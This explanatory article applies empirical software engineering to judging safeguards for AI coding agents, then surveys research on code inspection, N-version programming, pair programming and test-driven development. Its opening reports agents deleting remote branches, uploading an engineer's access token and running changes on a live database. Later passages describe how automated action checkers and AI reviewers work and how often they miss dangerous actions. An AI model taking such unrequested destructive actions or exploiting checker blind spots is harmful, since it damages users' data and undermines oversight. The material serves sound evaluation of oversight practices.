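# What empirical software engineering shows about validating AI oversight practices before adoption

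## Safeguards for AI-assisted coding and what it means to show that one works

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task described in ordinary language and works on it over many steps, sometimes for hours, editing files, running commands and submitting code changes. The code it writes may contain defects, and the commands it runs may do damage even if the code is good. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes cases from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to run changes against a live database.

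A safeguard is any practice or tool meant to stop AI-assisted development from causing defects or harm. Harm means loss in actual use (deleted data, leaked secrets, an outage), weighted by severity. Many safeguards are oversight practices, in which a person or another system checks what a coding agent does or writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 53% restricted what agents could access. To review the agent's code, 38% relied on automated tests and 12% on another AI tool.

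Testing whether these safeguards work is a job for empirical software engineering, which uses experiments and project records to evaluate ways of building software. Its researchers have spent decades studying earlier practices that also sounded obviously sensible, and they often found effects that were small, limited to certain conditions or inconsistent between studies.

### One change, from first command to release

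Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice when the payment page times out, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

The agent reads some files and then proposes a command that clears old payment records so that it can reproduce the bug. The developer may see a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the command-line version shows these prompts before the agent modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous. The prompt helps only if the developer notices that the database address in the command belongs to the live shop.

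An automated action check uses a model instead of the developer to decide whether an agent's actions can go ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project. A fast filter then gives a yes-or-no verdict on everything else and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower pass that reasons about the case before deciding. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own explanations, because Anthropic's engineers did not want the agent to talk the checker into a bad decision. OpenAI has a similar check for its agent Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the check's targets, which include sending secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, and destructive actions with a serious risk of irreversible damage.

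A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether its commands can reach the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. With the network closed, the command to clear payment records cannot reach the live database unless someone approves a step outside the boundary, but the sandbox does not prevent or detect an incorrect fix.

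Tests are the first safeguard. They run the shop's code and compare the results with what the team expects. If no test simulates a timeout, a fix that fails on timeouts will pass. GitHub's cloud agent also scans new code for known kinds of vulnerability, secrets left in the text and unsafe dependencies.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code. An AI reviewer may comment on, approve or reject the change first. GitHub warns that its own AI reviewer can overlook problems, especially in large or complex changes, and can report problems that do not exist. The standard measures of these failings are the miss rate, the share of bad items that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable items that it blocks or flags.

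Human review comes next. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request, so someone else has to review the code. The commands the agent ran while writing the code may have left no trace in it, as Wu and colleagues point out. If so, even an excellent code review would not reveal that one of those commands had deleted payment records.

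The last safeguard is staged release. The team gives the new version to perhaps one customer in a hundred, watches for duplicate charges, and then widens the release or withdraws it. Any mistake remaining at this point is an escaped defect, meaning one that surfaces only after the team has merged or released the change. Staged release can prevent most of the harm from a bug by limiting it to 1% of customers, even if the number of escaped defects stays the same. A study that counted only defects would therefore miss this benefit.

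### The same work without the safeguard

Validating a safeguard requires estimating how many defects, and how much harm, the same work would have produced without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because the team did the work only once, with the safeguard in place.

The usual substitute is to count what a safeguard catches, which is a poor measure because the count can be the same whether the safeguard helps or harms. Suppose the shop's AI reviewer flagged 40 real defects last quarter and the developers fixed them all. If the human reviewers would have found 30 of those anyway, the AI reviewer prevented only ten. If the human reviewers have also started to skim because a machine has already looked, they may now miss more than ten other defects that they used to catch, which would leave the shop worse off than before it installed the tool.

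Counting failures also gives each one equal weight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A safeguard that prevents a hundred scratch files from being overwritten but misses one source code leak would catch about 99% of failures while missing the most serious one.

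Comparing the months before and after adoption is not enough to show that a safeguard works. Third Bit's *Quantitative Methods*, a lesson on research methods for software developers, gives the example of a team that introduces AI coding tools in January and merges 15% more pull requests in February. Other changes between the two months may explain the increase, so the team needs a comparison group that did not get the tools.

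### Random assignment and chance, in one example

Even a comparison group can mislead. Suppose the shop lets its developers choose whether to use the AI reviewer, which has no effect, though nobody there knows this. With or without it, experienced developers let a defect escape in 5% of their changes and newcomers in 20%. But experienced developers like the tool and use it more, so it appears to reduce escaped defects.

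| | Changes by experienced developers | Changes by newcomers | Changes with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer on | 160 (8 with a defect) | 40 (8 with a defect) | 16 of 200, or 8% |
| AI reviewer off | 40 (2 with a defect) | 160 (32 with a defect) | 34 of 200, or 17% |

A useless tool appears to have halved the defect rate because of confounding. Experience affects both who uses the tool and how the code turns out, so in the raw comparison, the effect of experience looks like an effect of the tool. Furia and Torkar (2026) give a similar example in *Mitigating omitted variable bias in empirical software engineering*, with programmers' skill as the confounder and the choice of programming language in place of the AI reviewer. They add that collecting more data of the same kind does not correct the wrong answer and makes it look more certain.

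Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none (70% against 43%). Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how the survey had recruited them. The odds ratio, which is one group's odds of such approval divided by the other's, fell only from 3.02 to 2.76, so amount of use explains little of the gap. A trait the survey did not measure could still explain it.

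Random assignment also balances the traits nobody measured. If the shop tosses a coin for each change, both groups get about the same share of experienced developers, newcomers, careful people, tired people and hard tasks. In the example above, each group would then have about 25 defective changes in 200, and the false benefit would disappear.

What remains is chance. Imagine a randomised trial of a better AI reviewer, in which 25 of 200 changes without it have an escaped defect, against 17 of 200 with it. The rate drops from 12.5% to 8.5%, or four percentage points. A confidence interval shows the range of effects compatible with a result like this, and here the usual 95% interval runs from a reduction of ten points to an increase of two. The shop has learned rather little. (How many changes it would have needed is a matter for the later section on study designs.)

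Meta-analysis combines several studies to narrow that range. Most methods, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain, are variations on a weighted average:

combined effect = Σ(effect × weight) / Σ(weight)

The weight is most commonly 1 divided by the square of the study's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, so larger studies count for more. If a second company repeats the trial with 800 changes on each side, it might find a drop of two points, from 12.5% to 10.5%. The standard error is about 3.1 points in the first trial and 1.6 in the second, so the second gets nearly four times the weight. The combined estimate is a drop of 2.4 points, with an interval from a drop of 5.2 points to a rise of 0.3, so "no effect" is still just inside the range even with 2,000 code changes across the two trials.

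The calculation assumes that both trials estimate the same effect. Other versions let the true effect vary between studies, which is often more plausible when the teams, tools and tasks differ. No version corrects for bias in the studies themselves, and Deeks and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis of biased studies can be seriously misleading.

### Effect size

Studies of programming practices rarely share a unit. One counts defects, another counts passed tests, a third has experts grade the code. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary within the groups:

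g = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

s = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / [(n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1)] }

The group sizes are n₁ and n₂, and their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂. For example, 20 teams without a safeguard might average 8 escaped defects a quarter, with a standard deviation of 4, while 20 teams with it average 6, with a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is then √[(19 × 16 + 19 × 9) / 38] = √12.5, or about 3.54. Dividing the difference of 2 by 3.54 gives an effect size of 0.57, which a small-sample correction reduces to 0.55.

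That is ordinary for the field. In *Systematic Review of Effect Size in Software Engineering Experiments*, Kampenes, Dybå and colleagues reviewed 92 controlled experiments from 1993 to 2002 and were able to calculate 284 effect sizes, with a median of 0.60. They ignored the direction of each effect, so the median measures the typical difference between groups, not how often the new method did better. Only 29% of the experiments had reported any effect size.

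The standardised effect size depends on how varied the participants are, which matters when studies disagree. If the same two-defect improvement occurred among teams with twice the spread, the effect size would halve even though every team gained just as much. Cochrane, which publishes the main handbook for medical reviews, cautions about this. The effect size also does not show whether an improvement is worth having. Kampenes and colleagues note that a 1% gain in error detection would hardly matter for most software but might matter a great deal for safety-critical systems, particularly if the extra errors detected are the most serious ones.

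### Three claims that are easy to run together

"This safeguard works" can mean that a check catches faults in a test, that people use it as intended, or that it reduces escaped defects or harm in practice. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code includes evidence on all three, but the strength of that evidence varies considerably.

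The strongest evidence comes from testing. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded fault, a known defect or dangerous action that researchers plant to test whether a check catches it. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones, so easier cases can't explain the gap. But the testers worked in an environment made for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Real cases are also less clear-cut than planted ones. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. That is about nine misses, a count so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's engineers wrote that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative, since it is a large improvement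 on no checks at all but arguably a step back from a person who reads every request with care.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern harmless commands that even a perfectly attentive developer would approve. The planted commands provide better evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers' own reports are mixed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully while 20.6% said they approve by default. Among the developers in Wu's survey who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some type of action without a close look.

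To measure harm in practice, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is the right outcome to measure, but the sessions were not randomly assigned. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work with manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse even if the two methods were equally good.

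The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If, to use invented numbers, the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm would be about 6 and 7 per 10,000, and auto mode would have no advantage. The real flag rates may well favour auto mode. Without them, or a randomised comparison, the result is encouraging but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

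Teams adopted pair programming (two programmers working at one computer) and test-driven development (writing a failing test before the code that passes it) based on argument and experience, before most of the controlled studies were done. Safeguards for coding agents are also spreading ahead of the studies. According to Third Bit's *Conclusion*, effects on defect rates remain much less studied than speed on narrow tasks.

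## Inspection, independent versions and pair programming, 1976 to 2009

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, turned the informal habit of reading a colleague's program into a fixed procedure called inspection. His results looked excellent, but they raised two questions that apply to any oversight practice. Would somebody have found the same defects without the practice, and does a second reader find different defects from the first?

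### Fagan's inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) sets out a procedure that needs about four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester and a moderator, who ideally comes from another project. After an overview, each person studies the documents alone. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the coder, explains the material in his own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error and its severity and moves on, because the meeting is only for finding errors. Afterwards the author makes the corrections and the moderator checks them. If the corrections touch more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan advised stopping each meeting after two hours, when most teams start to miss more errors.

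Fagan reported that inspections of a 4,439-statement application, written by two programmers at the insurer Aetna, found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so he credited inspection with finding 82% of the errors. In a systems programming project, he put the share at about two thirds. He also reported that inspection raised coding productivity by 23% on part of a large operating system, and that the inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser group reading led by the code's author.

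The 82% is a share of only the errors that people eventually found. It also does not show how many of the 38 errors unit tests would have caught a little later. Fagan had a good reason to find them earlier anyway, because he put the cost of fixing an error late in a project at 10 to 100 times the cost of fixing it early. But he did not describe assigning programs to inspection or walk-through at random, and he warned that his figures could not represent every situation. He also reported that a third inspection, held after unit testing, lost 20 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, whereas the two earlier ones saved 94 and 51.

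The meeting is the hardest part of an inspection to arrange, since four busy people have to be free at the same time. Fagan believed reviewers found most errors there, and he used the preparation mainly for understanding the program. When later researchers had reviewers look for faults alone beforehand, the meeting added much less. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this in 1995 with graduate students who inspected requirements documents. In the meetings, the groups found some faults that no individual had noticed, but they also failed to record about as many that individuals had already found, so there was no net gain.

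CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* describes a later experiment at Bell Laboratories, in which Porter and colleagues compared reviews by one person, by several people and by formal teams with Fagan's roles. Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. A writer in *Communications of the ACM* asked whether inspectors need to meet at all and reported that the answer in several studies was "no" or "probably not". He also cited a 1997 literature survey by Bruce Hungerford, which reported that meetings delay a project by two weeks on average. These findings count against inspection meetings but not against having other people read the code, and most teams that review pull requests today do so without meeting.

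It is harder to establish whether review prevents escaped defects. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and compared components by review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed. They estimated that poor coverage was associated with up to two extra post-release defects in a component, and poor participation by reviewers with up to five. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and repeated the analysis on Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed a great deal depending on which other variables they included, and models without any measure of review fitted the defects as well or better. A component's size, authorship and past defects were better predictors. Changes that drew no discussion tended to be in files that already had a bad history, so that history may explain some of the apparent harm of weak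 review, which is the same confounding problem as in the AI reviewer example. Records of this kind could also easily hide a real benefit, so the reanalysis does not show that review is useless.

### What a second check adds

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voting program selects the majority output. Engineers were already using two-version systems in the 1980s for the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and for railway signals around Gothenburg. The case for the method depended on versions failing independently, because the chance of two failing on the same input would then be tiny, the product of two small probabilities.

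Anyone who stacks safeguards relies on similar arithmetic. For two checks,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose that a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of bad changes, and that 1,000 bad changes arrive. The first check lets 100 through. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 90 of those, and 10 get past both, or 1%. If the second check misses exactly the same changes as the first, all 100 get through and the team has paid for two checks to get the protection of one. The combined miss rate can therefore be anything up to 10%. When both checks have the same miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

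P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent checks.

Two checks can have correlated failures, meaning they miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, even if neither copies the other. It is enough for some cases to be harder than others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 bad changes are so obvious that both checks always catch them, and the other 200 are subtle enough that each check misses half. Each check still misses 10% overall. Because the checks fail independently on any one subtle change, both miss a quarter of the subtle changes, or 50, which makes the combined miss rate 5%.

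### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test the independence assumption and published it in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the shared mistakes that the researchers wanted to count.

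This produced 27 versions. Knight and Leveson ran each on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot account for it. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

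The shared mistakes came from flawed reasoning rather than carelessness. A program that tests whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form must check for both zero and 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second check. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Differences in the programmers' backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. Programs from the two universities failed on the same inputs, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests remove random slips and leave the misconceptions that people share.

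Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than its reputation. They had tested one small program, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, only less well than the theory predicted. Their paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million inputs for a single version and about 40 for a three-version system. Voting among three versions therefore made the software some 17 times more reliable, a worthwhile gain. If the versions had failed independently, at the individual rates Knight and Leveson had published, a three-version system would have failed about once per million inputs, an improvement of several hundred times.

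Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students had blamed the result on casual development by students. These critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates, and that nobody at UCLA had published a test of independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 versions, written with a method close to UCLA's, which had rejected independence too. In later work on why different faults can cause failures on the same input, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures. On the evidence of the time, the critics lost this argument because they had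 a conjecture about better methods but no data to set against two experiments.

Coding agents have made the experiment easier to repeat. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to agents from five vendors and collected 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 6 in Pascal, 57 in Python and 6 in Rust. The actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. Such similar counts would be consistent with a single set of difficult inputs causing failures in every language. The experiment again covers only one problem, and all the programs were written from the same specification. Still, using agents from different vendors clearly did not make the failures independent here, and AI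 reviewers may well have similar shared blind spots.

### Pair programming and its early evidence

In pair programming, a second reader is present while the code is written. One partner types while the other watches for mistakes and thinks ahead, and they swap roles from time to time. The practice spread as part of Extreme Programming, which Kent Beck began developing in 1996 with Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries. Extreme Programming requires pairs to write all production code. *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) made the standard early case for the practice. Cunningham and Jeffries were among its co-authors, so two of the method's founders helped assess one of its central practices.

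The article draws partly on a 1998 study by John Nosek at Temple University. Nosek had 15 experienced programmers work for up to 45 minutes on a hard problem from their own organisation, five of them alone and ten in pairs. The pairs produced better code and enjoyed the work more. Williams and colleagues report that the pairs used 60% more programmer time and finished 40% sooner, but those figures cannot both be right. If one person needs 100 minutes and a pair uses 160 between them, the pair finishes in 80, which is 20% sooner. Vanhanen and Lassenius, in *Effects of Pair Programming at the Development Team Level*, give the increase in programmer time in Nosek's study as 42%, which implies that the pairs finished 29% sooner. With five pairs and five individuals, all of these numbers are rough.

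The larger experiment took place at the University of Utah in 1999. Of 41 senior students, 13 worked alone and 28 in pairs, with a similar mix of grades in each group. Over four assignments, the pairs passed between 86% and 94% of the automated tests and the individuals between 70% and 78%. The pairs used 60% more programmer hours than the individuals on the first assignment, but after they got used to each other the extra time fell to as low as 15%.

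A gain of 10 to 17 percentage points for 15% more labour would be well worthwhile, but enthusiasm may explain part of it. All 28 students in the pairs had said they were interested in pairing, while only some of the soloists had, and several soloists handed work in late or not at all. The students also recorded their own hours, so the 15% figure may be inaccurate.

Comparing a pair to one person working alone also leaves out what else the second programmer could have done. Vanhanen and Lassenius cite an experiment by Matthias Müller, with experienced students, that compared pairs with solo programmers whose code was then reviewed. Quality was the same, and solo programming with review took slightly less effort. This comparison is more useful for a team that already reviews its code.

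### The trial with 295 consultants

In the biggest study, *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day each. Of these, 99 worked alone and 196 worked in pairs. After a practice task and a test of skill, everyone made the same four changes to one of two versions of a small program that controls a coffee machine. One version kept most of the logic in a central place. The other spread it over many small parts, which some experts consider the better design but which is harder to follow. Two reviewers then independently judged every solution.

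Overall, the pairs finished 8% sooner, used 84% more effort and produced 7% more correct solutions, which on its own looks like a poor deal. The averages hid large differences:

| Pairs compared with individuals | Time, simpler design | Correct solutions, simpler design | Time, complex design | Correct solutions, complex design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | +4% | +32% | +6% | +149% |
| Intermediates | −39% | −29% | −16% | +92% |
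| Seniors | −23% | −13% | +8% | −2% |
| All | −20% | −16% | +6% | +48% |

Juniors working alone on the complex design got 34% of solutions right, compared with 81% for seniors. Pairing raised the juniors' rate by 149%, to about 85%, which is about the same as seniors working alone. Pairing did not improve seniors' correctness on either design. On the simpler design, intermediates and seniors worked faster in pairs but made more mistakes.

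Two features of the study weaken these results. Arisholm (2008), in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, calls it a quasi-experiment because the individuals took part in 2001 and 2002 and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. Participants were randomly assigned to a design, but not to working alone or in pairs. The researchers can use the skill test to adjust for differences in ability, but not for everything else that might have changed among consultants in three years. The subgroups are also small. The 25 junior pairs were split between the two designs, so the 149% figure compares about a dozen pairs with 15 individuals. The effect is big, and it is plausible that pairing helps juniors with hard code, but the exact number is not very reliable.

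In *Are Two Heads Better than One*, Dyba, Arisholm and colleagues (2007) concluded that whether pair programming is better than programming alone depends on the programmers' expertise and the complexity of the task. They acknowledged that this conclusion rested mainly on one large study, the trial with the consultants.

### The 2009 meta-analysis

Two years later Hannay, Dybå and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined all 18 published experiments that reported enough data. Thirteen used students, four used professionals and one used both. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour pairs.

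| Outcome | Experiments | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 14 | 0.33 (0.07 to 0.60) | 64% |
| Duration | 11 | 0.54 (0.13 to 0.94) | 70% |
| Effort | 11 | −0.52 (−1.18 to 0.13) | 85% |

Programmers working in pairs produced somewhat better work and finished sooner, but probably used more labour. The effect on quality is small compared with the median effect size of 0.60 that Kampenes and colleagues found across software engineering experiments.

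The last column matters at least as much as the effects. I² estimates how much of the disagreement between studies reflects real differences and not chance:

I² = 100% × (Q − df) / Q

Here Q is the sum of the studies' squared distances from their common average, each weighted by the study's precision. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of studies minus one, which is the value Q would have on average if the studies differed only by chance. For quality, Q is 35.97 and df is 13, which gives 64%. Hannay and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between studies. This changes each study's weight from 1/v to 1/(v + τ²), where v is the study's squared standard error and τ² is the variance of the true effects.

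For quality, the variance between studies (τ²) is 0.14, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.37. If they follow a bell curve around the pooled effect of 0.33, about 95% of them lie between −0.4 and 1.1. A company's own teams might therefore see a large improvement, none, or a decline, even though the pooled result is a modest improvement.

Some of that spread comes from researchers measuring "quality" differently. It could mean test cases passed, correct solutions, student grades, features delivered or the complexity of the code. *Quality definitions and measurements in software engineering experiments on pair programming* (Oručević, 2009) examined 15 of these studies and found no consistent definition. It also noted that researchers who favoured pair programming relied more on subjective measures than neutral researchers did.

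The comparison group mattered too. In two experiments by Phongpaibul and Boehm, the teams without pairs held inspections, and these were the only two of the 11 experiments on effort in which pairs used less labour. Pairing looks expensive next to a programmer whose work nobody checks, and can look cheap next to Fagan's method. (Müller's reviews, which were less elaborate than full inspections, came out slightly cheaper than pairing.)

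Hannay and colleagues also looked for signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Small experiments are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If those with disappointing results go unpublished, one side will have too few studies. A method called trim and fill sets aside the unbalanced small studies, estimates the centre from the rest, then puts the studies back along with imaginary mirror images of them. For quality, it added six imaginary studies, and the pooled effect fell from 0.33 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.37.

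That would remove nearly all of the benefit, but the correction is uncertain. When the researchers also used a random-effects model for the trimming step, they found no missing studies, and the estimate stayed at 0.33. Small experiments might also differ from large ones for legitimate reasons, such as using different tasks. Hannay and colleagues treated the analysis as a test of how fragile the result is, and the result for quality is rather fragile. They advised pairing people on complex tasks when correctness matters, or on simple tasks when time is short. Both recommendations rely heavily on the trial with the consultants, which three of the four authors had helped to run.

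### What short tasks leave out

Many programmers who pair every day thought this research missed the point. Brodwall gives three reasons in *Pair programming research misses the most important point*. Better code may save money long after a short experiment has ended. Pairing also protects a team when somebody falls ill or leaves, because at least two people know every part of the program, and he knew of no study that had measured this. Finally, pairing is a skill that can take months to learn, and he thought the research had used only beginners. Sallyann Freudenberg, who had published several papers on pairing, objected in a comment on his post that she had nearly always studied people with at least six months' practice. Brodwall was therefore wrong about the research in general, but his criticism has some merit for the experiments that compared pairs with individuals, such as those at Utah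 and in Finland, where the students were still learning to pair.

The Finnish experiment, by Vanhanen and Lassenius, partly tests his claims. They formed five teams of four students, balanced for skill, chose at random which teams would pair, and had each team spend 400 hours building the same online casino. One of the three pairing teams gave up on pairing halfway through because its members found it inefficient, and the researchers excluded that team. Excluding it probably makes pairing look better, although the team's productivity did not recover after it stopped pairing.

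The two remaining pairing teams were 29% less productive than the solo teams over the whole project. Nearly all of the loss came from the first few features, while people were getting used to each other. After that, the pairing teams needed about 5% less effort per feature than the solo teams. The Utah students showed a similar pattern. A one-day trial therefore probably makes pairing look less productive than it is in the long run, as Brodwall suspected, although the learning period in both experiments was closer to days or weeks than months.

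Pairing also seemed to spread knowledge within teams. Developers in the pairing teams said they understood an average of 4.5 of the program's ten packages well, compared with 3.4 in the solo teams, and an average of 1.8 of the four team members knew each package well, compared with 1.4. These figures are self-ratings from 16 students, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Classroom studies give better evidence that pairing helps people learn. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (Umapathy and Ritzhaupt, 2017) combined results from 3,308 students and found that pairing improved assignments, exam results and pass rates. But those students were learning to program, which is different from learning a colleague's part of a large system.

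In the Finnish experiment, the pairing teams had about 8% fewer defects per feature than the solo teams when the developers considered their code finished. By delivery, though, the pairing teams had ten escaped defects in total and the solo teams had four, even though the solo teams had built more features. The solo teams had found and fixed more defects during system testing. Vanhanen and Lassenius suspected that the pairs tested less carefully because they relied on the review they had done while coding. With only four teams in the experiment, the difference in escaped defects could easily be chance. But if the explanation is right, adding a safeguard can make the delivered software worse, even when the safeguard works as intended, by making people less careful with the next one.

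The experiments provide almost no evidence on Brodwall's remaining point, that pair programming reduces the disruption from absence and turnover, because the consultants worked for one day and the students for a semester at most. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to follow working teams until people left.

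## Test-driven development, 1999 to 2021

Test-driven development (TDD) also became popular through Extreme Programming. Programmers had used it on and off for decades before Kent Beck described it in 1999, and many teams adopted it on his advice. Teams at Microsoft and IBM later reported 40% to 90% fewer defects, but most controlled experiments have found little or no improvement in quality.

### One cycle and its ingredients

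Suppose the online shop needs a function that calculates delivery charges. Delivery is free for orders of £50 or more and £5 for smaller orders. A developer using TDD begins by writing a test that checks that delivery is free for a £60 order. The test fails because the function does not exist yet. The developer then writes the least code that will pass the test, a function that returns zero for every order.

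The next test checks that a £20 order is charged £5. It fails, so the developer adds a condition that charges nothing if the total is above £50 and £5 otherwise. Both tests pass. A third test, for an order of exactly £50, fails because the condition should have been "£50 or more". The developer corrects it and runs all three tests again. Once they pass, the developer refactors the code, which means tidying it without changing what it does, perhaps by giving the number 50 a name. The developer then runs the tests once more. A whole cycle takes a few minutes.

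The practice has several ingredients:

- Tests come first, so the developer has to decide what the code should do before writing it.
- Steps are small. When a test fails, the mistake is probably in the last few lines.
- The tests stay in place as regression tests, which run again after every later change and reveal whether it has broken something that used to work.
- Refactoring keeps the code simple enough to change.

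Karac and Turhan (2018) point out in *What Do We (Really) Know about Test-Driven Development?* that writing tests first is only one part of TDD, though many people use "TDD" and "test-first" interchangeably. A developer could write the delivery function in the same small steps but test each piece just after coding it, which researchers call iterative test-last development. Or a developer could write the entire checkout system and test it at the end, if there is time, which TDD researchers usually call the waterfall approach. TDD differs from iterative test-last development mainly in the order of the tests, but from waterfall in nearly everything on the list, so what a study measures depends on which of the two it compares with TDD.

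### Beck's case for TDD

Beck wrote in 2002 that no study had categorically shown a difference between TDD and its alternatives in quality, productivity or fun (recounted in Gross, 2020, *Threats to Validity in TDD Research*). He recommended TDD because "the anecdotal evidence is overwhelming, and the secondary effects are unmistakable". He argued that writing the test first makes developers think about design early and lowers their stress about making mistakes. Others added that defects cost less to fix early, as Fagan had argued for inspections, and that TDD exposes many of them within minutes, while the developer still remembers the code.

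Some supporters went further than Beck. A textbook on agile development stated that research showed TDD substantially reduced defects. Shore, who co-wrote the book, later withdrew the statement in *AoA Correction* because the review cited in the book had called for more research. That review described an industry study in which participants spent one day on a small program, and it called the results suspect because the control group wrote very few tests.

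### The case studies at IBM and Microsoft

Maximilien and Williams, in *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, describe a team of nine engineers who used TDD to write software that controlled shop equipment such as receipt printers, cash drawers and barcode readers. The team produced about 71,000 lines of code and 2,400 automated tests. In the testing phase before release, the new software had 3.7 errors per thousand lines, 47% fewer than the 7.0 in an updated older version that another team had built without TDD. The result is more impressive because the other team knew the equipment well, while seven of the nine engineers were new to it.

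But the projects differed in much more than TDD. Before TDD, developers in this part of IBM usually wrote no unit tests (tests of one small piece of code), and they threw away most of those they did write. The new team also set up a system that assembled the whole program every day, ran all the tests and emailed the results to everyone. It planned its tests in the design documents and started using new project management software. A team that wrote 2,400 tests after writing the code and ran them every day might have done just as well.

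Nagappan and colleagues (2008) combined what appears to be the same IBM project with three projects at Microsoft. They compared each TDD team with a team that did not use TDD:

| TDD team | Reduction in defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| IBM device drivers | 39% |
| Microsoft Windows | 62% |
| Microsoft MSN | 76% |
| Microsoft Visual Studio | 91% |

Managers estimated that TDD had added 15% to 35% to initial development time. In *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* (Chang, 2009), Nagappan calls 35% "huge", since it adds about four months to a year-long project, but he expects lower maintenance costs to make up for it.

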